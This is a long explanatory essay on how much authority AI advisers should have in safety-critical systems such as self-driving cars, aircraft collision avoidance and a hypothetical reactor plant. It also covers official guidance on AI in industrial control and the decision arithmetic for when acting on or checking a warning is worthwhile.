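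Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes VLSA (vision-language-semantic-action), a model that gives the planner structured guidance about the meaning of a scene. VLSA does not control the car or output trajectories, which are the paths and speeds the car should follow. A fast system under formal safety rules keeps all safety-critical control. The company compares VLSA to an adult accompanying a young driver.

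Schwiger (2026) reports more detail from the company's January earnings call in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The fast layer handles steering, braking and lane keeping dozens of times a second. The slow layer outputs a shift in driving policy, such as driving more conservatively, avoiding overtaking or giving way more readily. The planner still computes trajectories, but with new priorities, so this is the third grade of influence. In one example, a police officer blocks a lane and signals the car to change course. The fast layer will avoid hitting the officer, and the slow layer should recognise the signal as an instruction.

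Mobileye says the slow model can run at a low rate because its decisions do not affect safety. This holds as long as the fast layer can detect and avoid every danger that bad guidance might lead to, but it is less convincing for dangers that only the slow model can recognise. If an officer is directing traffic away from a gas leak and the slow model misses the signal, the fast layer may detect nothing wrong with the road ahead. In its announcement, Mobileye does not give an error rate for the guidance or say how much weight the planner gives it, or whether it can make the car less cautious as well as more cautious.

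The limits on the adviser's influence are less clear in Waymo's system. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes two components that feed a shared decoder. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions. The other, a slower driving model trained using Google's Gemini, acts as the adviser and interprets rare and complex scenes. The decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. Since the decoder is a trained network, the adviser's influence presumably depends on what the decoder has learned and has no fixed cap.

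Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, but the slow vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to reroute or turn around. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called such signals "hints". It also said that vision-language models respond too slowly to steer a car from moment to moment and, used alone, judge positions and distances too poorly.

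The firm limit is a separate onboard layer that checks every trajectory the planner proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. It blocks any that violates them or risks a collision, whatever hint lay behind the plan. Waymo describes the layer as independent but also as AI-based, so it is not the small, fully tested module that nuclear regulators ask for. According to the company's earlier post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, one error in the decoder could affect both the plan and the check.

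Neither post states what share of trajectories the layer rejects, what the car does after a rejection, how long the slow model takes, or how often its hints are wrong. Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. This is strong evidence that the whole system is safe, but it does not show how much the slow model contributed.

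The veto also protects against the adviser's false alarms but not against hazards it misses. Jiang (2025) warns in *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* that vision-language models may hallucinate hazards. If Waymo's model reports a fire that does not exist, the validation layer should still block a dangerous U-turn, and a detour would delay the passengers by a few minutes. If the model misses a real fire, a path toward it through clear lanes might pass every physics and traffic-law check.

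Some of Waymo's competitors, including Tesla and Wayve, use end-to-end networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios pointed out that the standards he favours also benefit Waymo, which has a long head start.

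### A warning system that can take the controls

The F-16's Auto GCAS, which rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016, belongs to the highest grade. It replaced an approach that relied on warnings alone. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a U.S. Air Force F-16 under control flew into the ground, with 24 deaths. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the aircraft had received six different warning systems without any change in the accident rate per flight hour. Incapacitated pilots could not respond to a warning. Other pilots found that the warnings came too early and ignored them or switched them off.

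Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As the margin shrinks, arrow-like symbols converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

Engineers used flight tests to set the timing of the automatic recovery system. Pilots who dived at the ground from many angles did not want to get within about 1.5 seconds of the point where recovery would be too late. The engineers set the system to act 0.25 to 0.8 seconds before that point. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system seldom interrupts deliberate flying. The pilot can also add to the manoeuvre. The first pilot the system saved pulled harder than it did and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than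 the system would have alone.

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists three design rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, fight and keep close formation, and act only when a collision with the ground requires it.
3. Prevent collisions.

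Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it comes last in the order of priorities. In the open-source version documented in FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the system switches itself off if it cannot confirm that its orientation sensors are correct, because a pull-up based on a wrong reading could fly a sound aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing if it cannot confirm that a collision is imminent. The designers accept some missed rescues so that pilots leave the system switched on.

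According to Shapiro, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.18%, and test flights cannot cover every situation that arises in service. The operational record is more persuasive. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system had no accident of this kind in more than eight years.

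These results support giving a warning system authority when the danger is easy to define and the warned party may be unable to act. They give less support for extending authority to an adviser like the one in the reactor plant. Auto GCAS compares a predicted path with a map, and its designers could measure in flight how late it can act. A language model that infers from vibration data and a technician's note that a bearing is failing has no equally clear threshold for acting.

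A civilian version would have less power over the aircraft. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), proposes that a system for small aircraft send its commands through the ordinary autopilot, which moves the controls only at its normal rates whatever command it receives. A fault in the collision system could then request a bad manoeuvre but could not throw the controls to their limits. The pilot could also disconnect the system at once. The report is a contractor's proposal, not FAA policy.

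### MCAS and the growth of a narrow function

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was an automatic control function, not an adviser, but it shows what can go wrong at the same grade of influence. Its one narrow task was to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high in manual flight with the flaps up. It did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

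Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, the company kept the function's name and purpose but extended it to low speeds, where a control surface has less effect, and roughly quadrupled the limit to 2.5 degrees.

The limit also applied to each activation separately. When the pilots moved the stabilizer back with the switches on the control column, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. A limit on each movement does not limit the total when a function can repeat the movement. The FAA (2022) review of the aircraft lists this repetition as a safety issue, along with the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and the extent of the stabilizer movement.

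All three contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* recounts that in each case one faulty sensor set off repeated nose-down commands, and the pilots did not diagnose the problem as quickly as Boeing had assumed. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reports that congressional investigators found fault with Boeing's engineering, its candour and the government's oversight, rather than blaming a single failure.

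Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about pilots. Early in the programme, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In the final design, a full activation moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, so a pilot who needed ten seconds would begin to respond only after the movement was complete.

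The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and stays inactive if they disagree too much. It acts only once per episode of high angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone. An adviser in the reactor plant could have similar limits. It might start the standby pump only when vibration and motor current both look abnormal, and only once before an operator reviews the case. If the designers later allowed it to reduce the feed as well, they would have to repeat the analysis of what could happen if the adviser were wrong, because the old analysis covered only starting the pump.

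### Authority only to add caution

At any grade of influence, designers can restrict an adviser to changes that make the system more cautious. The reactor's adviser, for example, could lower the maximum load but not raise it, and a car's adviser could lengthen the following distance but not shorten it. The examples of guidance from Mobileye's earnings call would all make the car more cautious.

The argument for the rule is that if every command the controller may currently choose is safe, and the adviser can only remove commands, the remaining commands are safe too. A wrong or manipulated adviser can then waste time and reduce output but cannot cause an accident. The designers would not need to prove that the adviser is reliable, just as Simplex does not rely on a proof about the primary controller.

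The argument fails if the adviser removes a command that the system is about to need. Stopping, the usual example of a cautious act, can cause a crash on a motorway. Suppose two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The adviser in the first car reports an obstacle that does not exist, and the car brakes at 6 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first after about four seconds, with a difference in speed of 9 m/s. If the first car had slowed at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind had reacted in the same way, the gap would have shrunk by less than four metres. So a one-way rule for cars should limit how abruptly the adviser can add caution.

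Aircraft have a similar problem in three dimensions. Burns told Air Force Magazine that Auto GCAS's pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft. The companion system for avoiding other aircraft therefore has nine manoeuvres, one of which pushes the nose down, and engineers had to work out which system takes priority when the two conflict. Slower aircraft may be unable to climb over the terrain. The FAA VAIL Project gives them at least three options: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

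Whether a change is cautious also depends on the hazard. MCAS always acted by lowering the nose, which looks cautious because it reduces the angle of attack and moves an aircraft away from a stall. But lowering the nose was the most dangerous thing it could do close to the ground with a false reading. In the reactor, slowing the coolant pump would protect a worn bearing but make a runaway more likely. A rule that let the adviser reduce any setting would allow it to slow the pump.

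Sometimes the right response is a less cautious one. A car stopped on a railway crossing needs to move forward, and Waymo's car may have to turn around in front of a burning vehicle. One-way authority would block such advice or force the designers to define caution so broadly that it covered almost anything.

The rule works best where engineers can list the cautious changes in advance and show that each is safe in every state where the adviser may use it. These might include slowing the feed and starting the standby pump earlier in the reactor, or gradually lowering a car's top speed. Any other change would have to pass the same recoverability check as the controller's own commands.

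A one-way adviser also cannot undo its own restrictions. If it lowers the pump's load because of a vibration reading that turns out to come from a loose sensor, the load stays low until something else raises it. The designers can make each restriction expire after a set time unless the adviser renews it, or have an operator lift it. An expiry time suits minor restrictions, but after a warning of a serious fault, it could restore full load before anyone has inspected the pump.

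### Official guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible but false information.

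The guidance does not define "safety decision", so applying it to an adviser takes some interpretation. A language model that can trip the reactor or veto a coolant command is clearly making safety decisions, while one that writes to the maintenance log is not. Cases in between are less clear. If the controller must answer the model's warnings, the controller still makes the decision, but a false warning could mislead it. The agencies recognise this danger for human operators, warning that false information from an AI system can lead people to run equipment unsafely and that alarm errors can distract operators and cause further mistakes.

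The agencies distinguish passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. A plant can put a passive system's recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. Active systems call for more care, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to create points where a person can intervene. They hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

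Human oversight takes time, as the ten-second response in Boeing's simulator showed. No operator could have approved an Auto GCAS recovery with less than a second left. In the reactor, a person can therefore review warnings about slow wear, while the fallback controller acts without waiting for approval. This division fits the guidance, which classes some conventional safety systems as automation without machine learning and whose main cautions are about learned models and language models.

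Under the failsafe advice, plants must prepare to lose the AI system. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds for doing so, such as a minimum level of AI performance. They should add the AI's new failure modes to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. Operators also need to keep their manual skills, since manual control is a useful fallback only if they still know how to run the plant.

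The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI permanent access to the network. In their example, a predictive-maintenance system has read-only access. An adviser with that connection can analyse vibration data and recommend an inspection, but it cannot start a pump. The connection limits the adviser to the lower grades of influence, whatever its instructions permit. It also prevents the adviser from helping directly in an emergency.

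The guidance is voluntary, and its version history lists only the original text of December 3, 2025. The online edition, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, gives the same advice on oversight and failsafes. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced that six of the nine agencies had issued separate guidance on AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) does not replace the earlier guidance. According to CyberScoop, the new document recommends that a person approve high-impact actions and that the system's designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are. Under that recommendation, neither the controller nor the adviser in the reactor plant could reclassify a shutdown as routine to avoid asking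 the operator.

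## When a warning is strong enough to justify action

The controller, the arbiter or an operator must decide whether to act on the adviser's warning. The right decision depends on how likely the warning is to be true, how much loss stopping would cause and how much it would prevent, and whether there is time to check first.

### How likely a warning is to be true

In the earlier count of 1,000 shifts, most warnings were false because failing pumps were rare. The next example uses invented numbers. The reactor is heading for a cooling failure in only one shift out of 1,000, so the base rate is 0.001. The adviser gives one verdict per shift, with a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02.

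The general formula divides the true warnings by all warnings:

*p* = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Here, *p* is the probability that a warning is true. With the reactor's numbers, *p* = 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.01998) = 0.0454, or about 4.5%. Equivalently, a warning multiplies the odds of a hazard by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 47.5 for this adviser, so the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:21.

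People often overestimate this probability. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast-cancer screening with a base rate of 1%, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, but physicians have mistaken the 80% detection rate for that probability. An operator who hears that the reactor's adviser "catches 95% of failures" could make the same mistake and treat a 4.5% chance of failure as near certainty.

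Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few hazards. If the adviser's false-alarm rate fell to 0.01, *p* would rise to 8.7%, while a perfect detection rate would raise it only to 4.8%. The base rate matters most. If the pump is old and the cooling fails in one shift out of 100, the same warning is correct 32% of the time. Operators should use the base rate for this pump in its present condition, but without counting the same evidence twice. For example, if the adviser warned because of a maintenance note, that note cannot also justify a higher base rate.

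Both rates also need a unit. If the adviser gives one verdict per shift, a false-alarm rate of 2% means about one false warning every 50 shifts. If it gave a verdict every minute and its errors were independent, the same rate would mean nearly ten false warnings in an eight-hour shift. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which tests warnings of hidden road hazards, limits of 1%, 2% and 5% on false alarms per time window led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. The sample contained only about six minutes of such driving, so the first figure represents six alarms, but even a much lower rate would annoy a driver.

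### The threshold for stopping

Let *C* be the cost of stopping the reactor and *L* the loss that stopping would avoid. If the plant stops, it pays *C* whether or not the warning is true. If it carries on, it loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pL*. Stopping is cheaper on average when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose that a runaway would cost $5 million and that stopping in time would prevent it. If a stop costs $50,000, because the batch can be saved, the threshold is 1%. If it costs $500,000, because the batch is ruined and the vessel needs cleaning, the threshold is 10%. After the adviser's warning, the probability of a runaway is 4.5%, so the expected loss from carrying on is about $227,000. The same warning therefore justifies stopping in the first case but not in the second.

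The threshold also shows how many false alarms a plant can afford if it stops at every warning. Rearranging the two formulas gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

[base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × detection rate × (*L* − *C*)/*C*

This is 9.4% when a stop costs $50,000 and 0.86% when it costs $500,000. The adviser's rate of 2% lies between them.

*L* is the loss that stopping avoids, which may be less than the whole loss. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to bridges, where closure becomes preferable once the expected loss from failure exceeds the cost of closing. But a closed bridge can still collapse, in which case closure saves the people who would have been on it but not the bridge. If stopping the reactor prevented only half of all runaways, *L* would be $2.5 million and both thresholds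 would double.

The bridge calculation puts a monetary value on lives. A plant that wants to avoid this can set a ceiling on *p* and stop whenever *p* exceeds it, whatever the cost. With a ceiling of 4%, for example, the plant would have to stop after this warning even if stopping cost $500,000.

### What a check is worth

The controller can run a check before deciding whether to stop the plant. Suppose the check detects 90% of real cooling hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. Suppose also that, for a given pump condition, the check is just as likely to be wrong whether or not the adviser has warned. The check would be less useful if it tended to make the same errors as the adviser.

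Before the check, the probability of a hazard is 4.54%. The check gives these results:

| Result | How often it occurs after a warning | Probability of a hazard after it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8.9% | 46% |
| All-clear | 91.1% | 0.5% |

An alarm raises the probability above both thresholds, and an all-clear lowers it below both, so the plant should stop after an alarm and carry on after an all-clear, whichever stopping cost applies.

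If a stop costs $50,000, the best choice without the check is to stop. With the check, the plant stops 8.9% of the time, at an average cost of about $4,400. It also misses a tenth of the real hazards, for an average loss of about $22,700. The total is about $27,100, so the check is worth about $23,000 before subtracting its own cost.

If a stop costs $500,000, the best choice without the check is to carry on, at an expected loss of $227,000. With the check, stopping costs about $44,300 on average and missed hazards again cost $22,700, for a total of about $67,000. The check is therefore worth about $160,000. It is worth more here because it prevents most of the runaways that the plant would otherwise have risked, whereas in the cheaper case it only avoids unnecessary stops.

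A perfect check would be worth about $48,000 in the first case and $204,000 in the second. No check can be worth more than a perfect one, so the plant can reject any that costs more than these amounts without measuring how good it is.

A check is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision, however much uncertainty it removes. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much a company should pay for further testing of an AI model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. For 100 images of welds in which the metal had not penetrated fully, the testing was worth at most £5,107. The costs of the different inspection methods were close, so better knowledge of the model's reliability could change which method was best. For sound welds, more testing was worth nothing, even though the model was not perfect on them, because the best method was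 already clear.

### What delay costs

While the plant checks a warning, the reactor may leave the recoverable set, making the hazard unrecoverable. Let *u* be the probability that a real hazard becomes unrecoverable before the check is finished. The delay matters only for hazards that the check would catch, since the plant misses the others anyway. A real hazard that the check would catch is present after 4.1% of warnings, and each one that becomes unrecoverable costs $5 million, so the delay reduces the value of checking by about $204,000 × *u*.

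| Chance that a real hazard becomes unrecoverable during the check | Value of checking if a stop costs $50,000 | Value of checking if a stop costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $22,900 | $160,000 |
| 5% | $12,700 | $149,700 |
| 10% | $2,500 | $139,500 |
| 20% | −$18,000 | $119,100 |
| 50% | −$79,300 | $57,800 |
| 80% | −$140,500 | −$3,400 |

The break-even point is about 11% when stopping causes little disruption and about 78% when it causes a lot. The gap is large because the alternative to checking is different in each case. When stopping causes little disruption, the alternative is to stop at once, which would have averted every hazard that the delay makes unrecoverable. When stopping is very disruptive, the alternative is to carry on, which would have averted none of them, so a late check can still help.

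In the expensive case, the check loses its value when the chance that stopping no longer helps reaches 78%, because even an alarm then doesn't justify a stop. After an alarm, the hazard is 46% likely, and stopping has a 22% chance of helping. Multiplying these gives about 10%, which is the stopping threshold.

To use these limits, engineers have to convert *u* into minutes. Suppose a real hazard is equally likely to become unrecoverable at any moment in the hour after the warning. Then the check must take less than about 7 minutes if a stop costs $50,000 and less than about 47 minutes if it costs $500,000. If the plant can lower the feed during the check, the reactor heats more slowly and both limits become longer.

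Waiting for the next routine reading is also a way to check a warning. In Li and colleagues' framework, the bridge manager regularly compares the cost of closing the bridge now with the cost of keeping it open until the next decision. The second cost accounts for the chance of failure in the meantime and the expected cost of deciding again with newer data. A manager can make many such decisions while a bridge deteriorates over months, but a reactor operator may not have time to wait for another reading after a pump stops.

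*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) measured how often checking first is the best choice in a simulated chemical plant. In the simulation, the readings from one group of sensors have stopped changing because either a network link has failed, which takes about 40 minutes to repair, or an input module has frozen, which takes about an hour to replace. The wrong repair leaves the plant running on old readings while it drifts towards an automatic shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and gives the right answer 97% of the time.

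The simulator ran each possible action under both causes, and the results were weighted by how likely each cause was given the available evidence. Gathering evidence first was best in 15.5% of these ambiguous decisions when incidents occurred in their usual proportions and a backup channel for the readings was always available. In a harder set of incidents, it was best in 33.1% of the ambiguous decisions without a backup channel and 12.5% of those with one. Switching to a backup takes about a minute, has little downside and is easy to reverse. It also helps under either cause and can expose a frozen module. A low-downside, reversible response like this can make a separate check unnecessary.

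When the simulator scored actions with the true cause already known, checking was best in only 1.1% to 1.3% of all decisions, because there was nothing left to find out. Incident reviews could have the same bias if they treat a two-minute check as wasted time whenever the first guess turns out to be right. Training a decision rule on a fairer comparison, which didn't assume the cause was known, reduced avoidable cost by 27% in the hard cases without a backup but made little difference where a backup existed. All the incidents were simulated faults, and the fairer comparison covered only one pair of causes.

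### Why checking pays only in a middle range

A plant should check more when it has more to lose, but only up to a point, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* They study AI agents that act on stored information that may be out of date, such as a customer's address. Before sending routine documents, the agent should use the address without checking, because a check would be more trouble than a mistake. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address. If the potential loss is higher still and the check could be wrong, it should skip the check and refuse to send the item.

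The proof holds the probability of error fixed and raises only the loss. The result of the check can change the agent's decision only when the loss is in a middle range. Below that range, the agent would go ahead even after a bad result, and above it, the agent would refuse even after a good one, since a fallible check always leaves some doubt.

In the reactor, refusing means stopping, and each limit is the cost of stopping divided by the probability of a hazard after an alarm or an all-clear. Wang and colleagues assume a check that is equally reliable in both directions, but the same argument works for the reactor's check. If a stop costs $50,000, the lower limit is $50,000 ÷ 0.46, or about $108,000. If a runaway would cost less than this, the plant should carry on even after an alarm. The upper limit is $50,000 ÷ 0.005, or about $10 million. If a runaway would cost more than this, the expected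 loss is greater than the cost of stopping even after an all-clear. The $5 million runaway lies between the two limits. If it would cost $20 million instead, the plant should stop without checking.

These limits assume the check is free. If it costs $10,000, the range shrinks to potential losses between about $350,000 and $7.8 million. If it costs more than about $40,600, the plant should never use it, whatever the potential loss. The check is worth the most when the potential loss is about $1.1 million, because stopping and carrying on are then equally good and a little evidence can decide between them.

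A more reliable check raises the upper limit. If the reactor's check detected 99% of hazards instead of 90%, the probability of a hazard after an all-clear would be only 0.05%, and the limit would rise from $10 million to about $100 million. With a perfect check, there is no upper limit as long as the check costs less than the average saving from avoiding unnecessary stops, which is (1 − *p*) × *C*, or about $47,700 here. If a perfect check costs more than that, the plant should stop at once when the potential loss is high.

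Wang and colleagues also tested a program that decides when an agent should check. They varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and the stored information the same, and ran 500 cases at each of three levels. The program checked in 0%, 15.8% and 62.8% of cases as the loss rose. At the highest level it let no harmful actions through, whereas a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. The experiment supports the claim that checking should at first increase with the loss, but only the proof supports the claim that it should stop again at very high losses.

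In the main test, the program reduced the cost of checking by a third compared with a version that chose its checks in advance, and neither allowed a harmful action based on outdated information. But an approved action went ahead in only 44% of cases, so caution probably explains part of the safety record. In a second environment, harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases. The program also applies a ceiling like the one suggested for the reactor. It does not proceed if the chance of serious harm is above 5%, even when going ahead would cost less on average.

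### How many false alarms a robot can afford

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acting on alarms helps in practice. It studied two AI models that control simulated robot arms, and monitors that raise an alarm when a task seems to be failing. In one example, a block slips from a loose grasp and lands where the arm can hardly reach it. The robot could keep trying until its time runs out, or the alarm could trigger a reset and a fresh attempt.

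The experiment started with 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed. The researchers saved the complete simulation state every eight or ten steps. They then restarted the simulation repeatedly from saved states, sometimes letting the robot continue and sometimes making it perform a fixed recovery movement first. This produced 128,340 branches, which show what each response could have achieved from the same starting point. The researchers calculated the value of stopping and resetting from the costs and durations of the original runs.

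Their break-even formula for stopping and resetting has the same structure as the reactor's:

break-even false-alarm rate = [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] × *S*/*W*

- *q* is the share of runs that fail.
- *S* is the average saving per failed run. It equals the share of failures detected, times the cost of one step, times the number of steps saved by stopping early.
- *W* is the extra cost of a false alarm. It consists of a reset and the expected cost of completing the task again, adjusted for the difference between the time already spent and the time that the interrupted run would have taken.

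One of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 13.7% of its runs on the main test. The simplest monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, detected 88% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Measured in resets, *S* was about 0.08 and *W* about 1.24, so the break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms was worse than ignoring them by 0.08 resets per completed task.

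Acting on warnings from an ideal detector that recognized every failure at the first step would be justified only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with this model and 2.0% to 2.4% with the other. On these main tests, none of the real monitors proved better than never intervening. Across all the test sets used to compare evaluation methods, the monitors passed 61 of 75 assessments based on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but none of the 15 based on the cost calculation.

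The low ceiling depends heavily on the cost model, in which a reset costs one unit and a typical successful run only 0.1. Every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time without damaging anything, so catching a failure even at the first step saved only about 0.23 resets, while a false alarm cost more than one. In the reactor, by contrast, a runaway costs 10 or 100 times as much as a stop. If each robot failure also caused damage worth one reset, and an immediate stop would prevent that damage, extending the formula to include it would raise the ideal detector's ceiling for OpenVLA-OFT from about 3% to about 14%.

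The ceiling also rises when failures are more common. It was about 10% with a deliberately weakened model, and one type of monitor reduced costs in three of six tests under weakened conditions. Changing the value placed on time did not by itself make the simplest monitor worth using. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues valued the time of a typical successful run at 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and acting on the monitor's alarms still cost more than ignoring them.

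The value of an alarm also depended on the response it triggered, so an adviser's record with one response is a poor guide to its value with another. Only 14 of OpenVLA-OFT's 66 failures on the main test had any point from which simply continuing would probably have succeeded, but the number rose to 34 when the recovery movement was also available. Using that movement instead of a reset reduced the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor became clearly worthwhile on the main tests. In the weakened conditions, the movement often made recovery less likely.

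### When interruptions do more harm than good

A warning can also harm the controller's own work. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studied critics, models that watch a language-model agent and predict whether it will fail. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The second method resembles an adviser that only sends messages to a controller.

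They compared the same tasks with and without the critic. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone but completes with the critic, while a disruption is the reverse. The recovery rate is the share of failures that the critic turns into successes, and the disruption rate is the share of successes that it turns into failures. The critic improves the overall success rate only if

failure rate without the critic > disruption rate ÷ (recovery rate + disruption rate)

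The critic was accurate, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it never raised the success rate on questions that required combining several facts. On those questions, the success rate of the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5% at best. On a test of general assistant tasks, it fell from 47% to 17%. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, which often led the agent to abandon a right answer it had already found.

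The critic helped only on simulated household chores, where the agents usually failed. The largest gain was 2.8 percentage points, from 5.8% to 8.6%, for the agent built on Qwen-3-8B. This is close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

Even a perfect critic, one that interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have gained only 4 to 8 points on the factual questions. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points. That option works for questions with a written answer, but not for running a reactor, where an operator can't try twice and keep the better outcome.

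Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the critic, to estimate the failure, recovery and disruption rates before deployment. They advise deploying the critic only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. In their 50-task pilot on household chores, the agent failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted a gain. But an agent that succeeds 11% of the time completes only five or six of 50 tasks, so a single pass gives a very rough estimate of the disruption rate. In a reactor with one hazard in 1,000 shifts, a pilot of 100 shifts would probably contain no real hazard, and engineers would have to estimate the recovery rate in a simulator.

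The criterion also counts every recovery and disruption equally. That is reasonable for test questions but not for the reactor, where a recovery may prevent a $5 million runaway and a disruption may spoil a $50,000 batch. With those costs, the plant could accept up to 100 disruptions for each recovery, rather than the one it could accept if they were equally costly.

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a better signal than the probability of failure. Two agents may be equally likely to fail, but a stronger model might be able to rescue only one of them. In simulated household tasks, the researchers returned to the same point to try each of three options, which were continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was high, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the risk score could not distinguish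 between the two groups. Adjusting one such score to match actual failure rates almost eliminated its calibration error but did not improve the decisions.

Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over, instead of the risk of failure, reduced the avoidable loss from 0.51 to 0.09 on the study's scale. In a test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked, a controller trained this way handed over less often than one triggered by predicted failure (35% of tasks against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two tests of reasoning, where intervening could help less.

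A warning about the reactor should therefore include an estimate of what stopping would still achieve. A 4.5% chance of a runaway justifies a $50,000 stop while the emergency cooling can still control the temperature. Once the reaction produces more heat than the cooling can remove, the same stop may prevent little of the loss, and the money is better spent on injecting the substance that ends the reaction and evacuating the building.

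## How to check a warning before acting on it

After the adviser's warning, the chance of a cooling failure in the reactor is still only about 4.5%. The operator, or software outside the controller, can check the warning with the following procedure.

### A checking procedure

Suppose that the warning "bearing wear likely on pump A" arrives at 14:00, and that stopping the reactor would cost $500,000.

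1. Confirm the source and the age of the data. The operator verifies that the message came from the adviser, that the sensor really is on pump A and not on the standby pump, and that the latest reading dates from 13:58.
2. Restate the warning as a claim that a measurement could contradict. "Bearing wear likely" becomes "the bearing housing is at least 15 °C hotter than normal at this load".
3. Seek evidence that the adviser did not use. It has already analysed vibration, motor current, coolant flow and the maintenance notes, so the operator sends a technician to the pump with an infrared thermometer.
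4. Set a deadline and a default. The earlier example allowed about 47 minutes at this stopping cost, so the operator chooses 14:30. If no result has come by then, the plant does whatever was best without a check, which in this case is to carry on.
5. Hold a reversible precaution in the meantime. The operator saves the current readings and lowers the feed to 80%.
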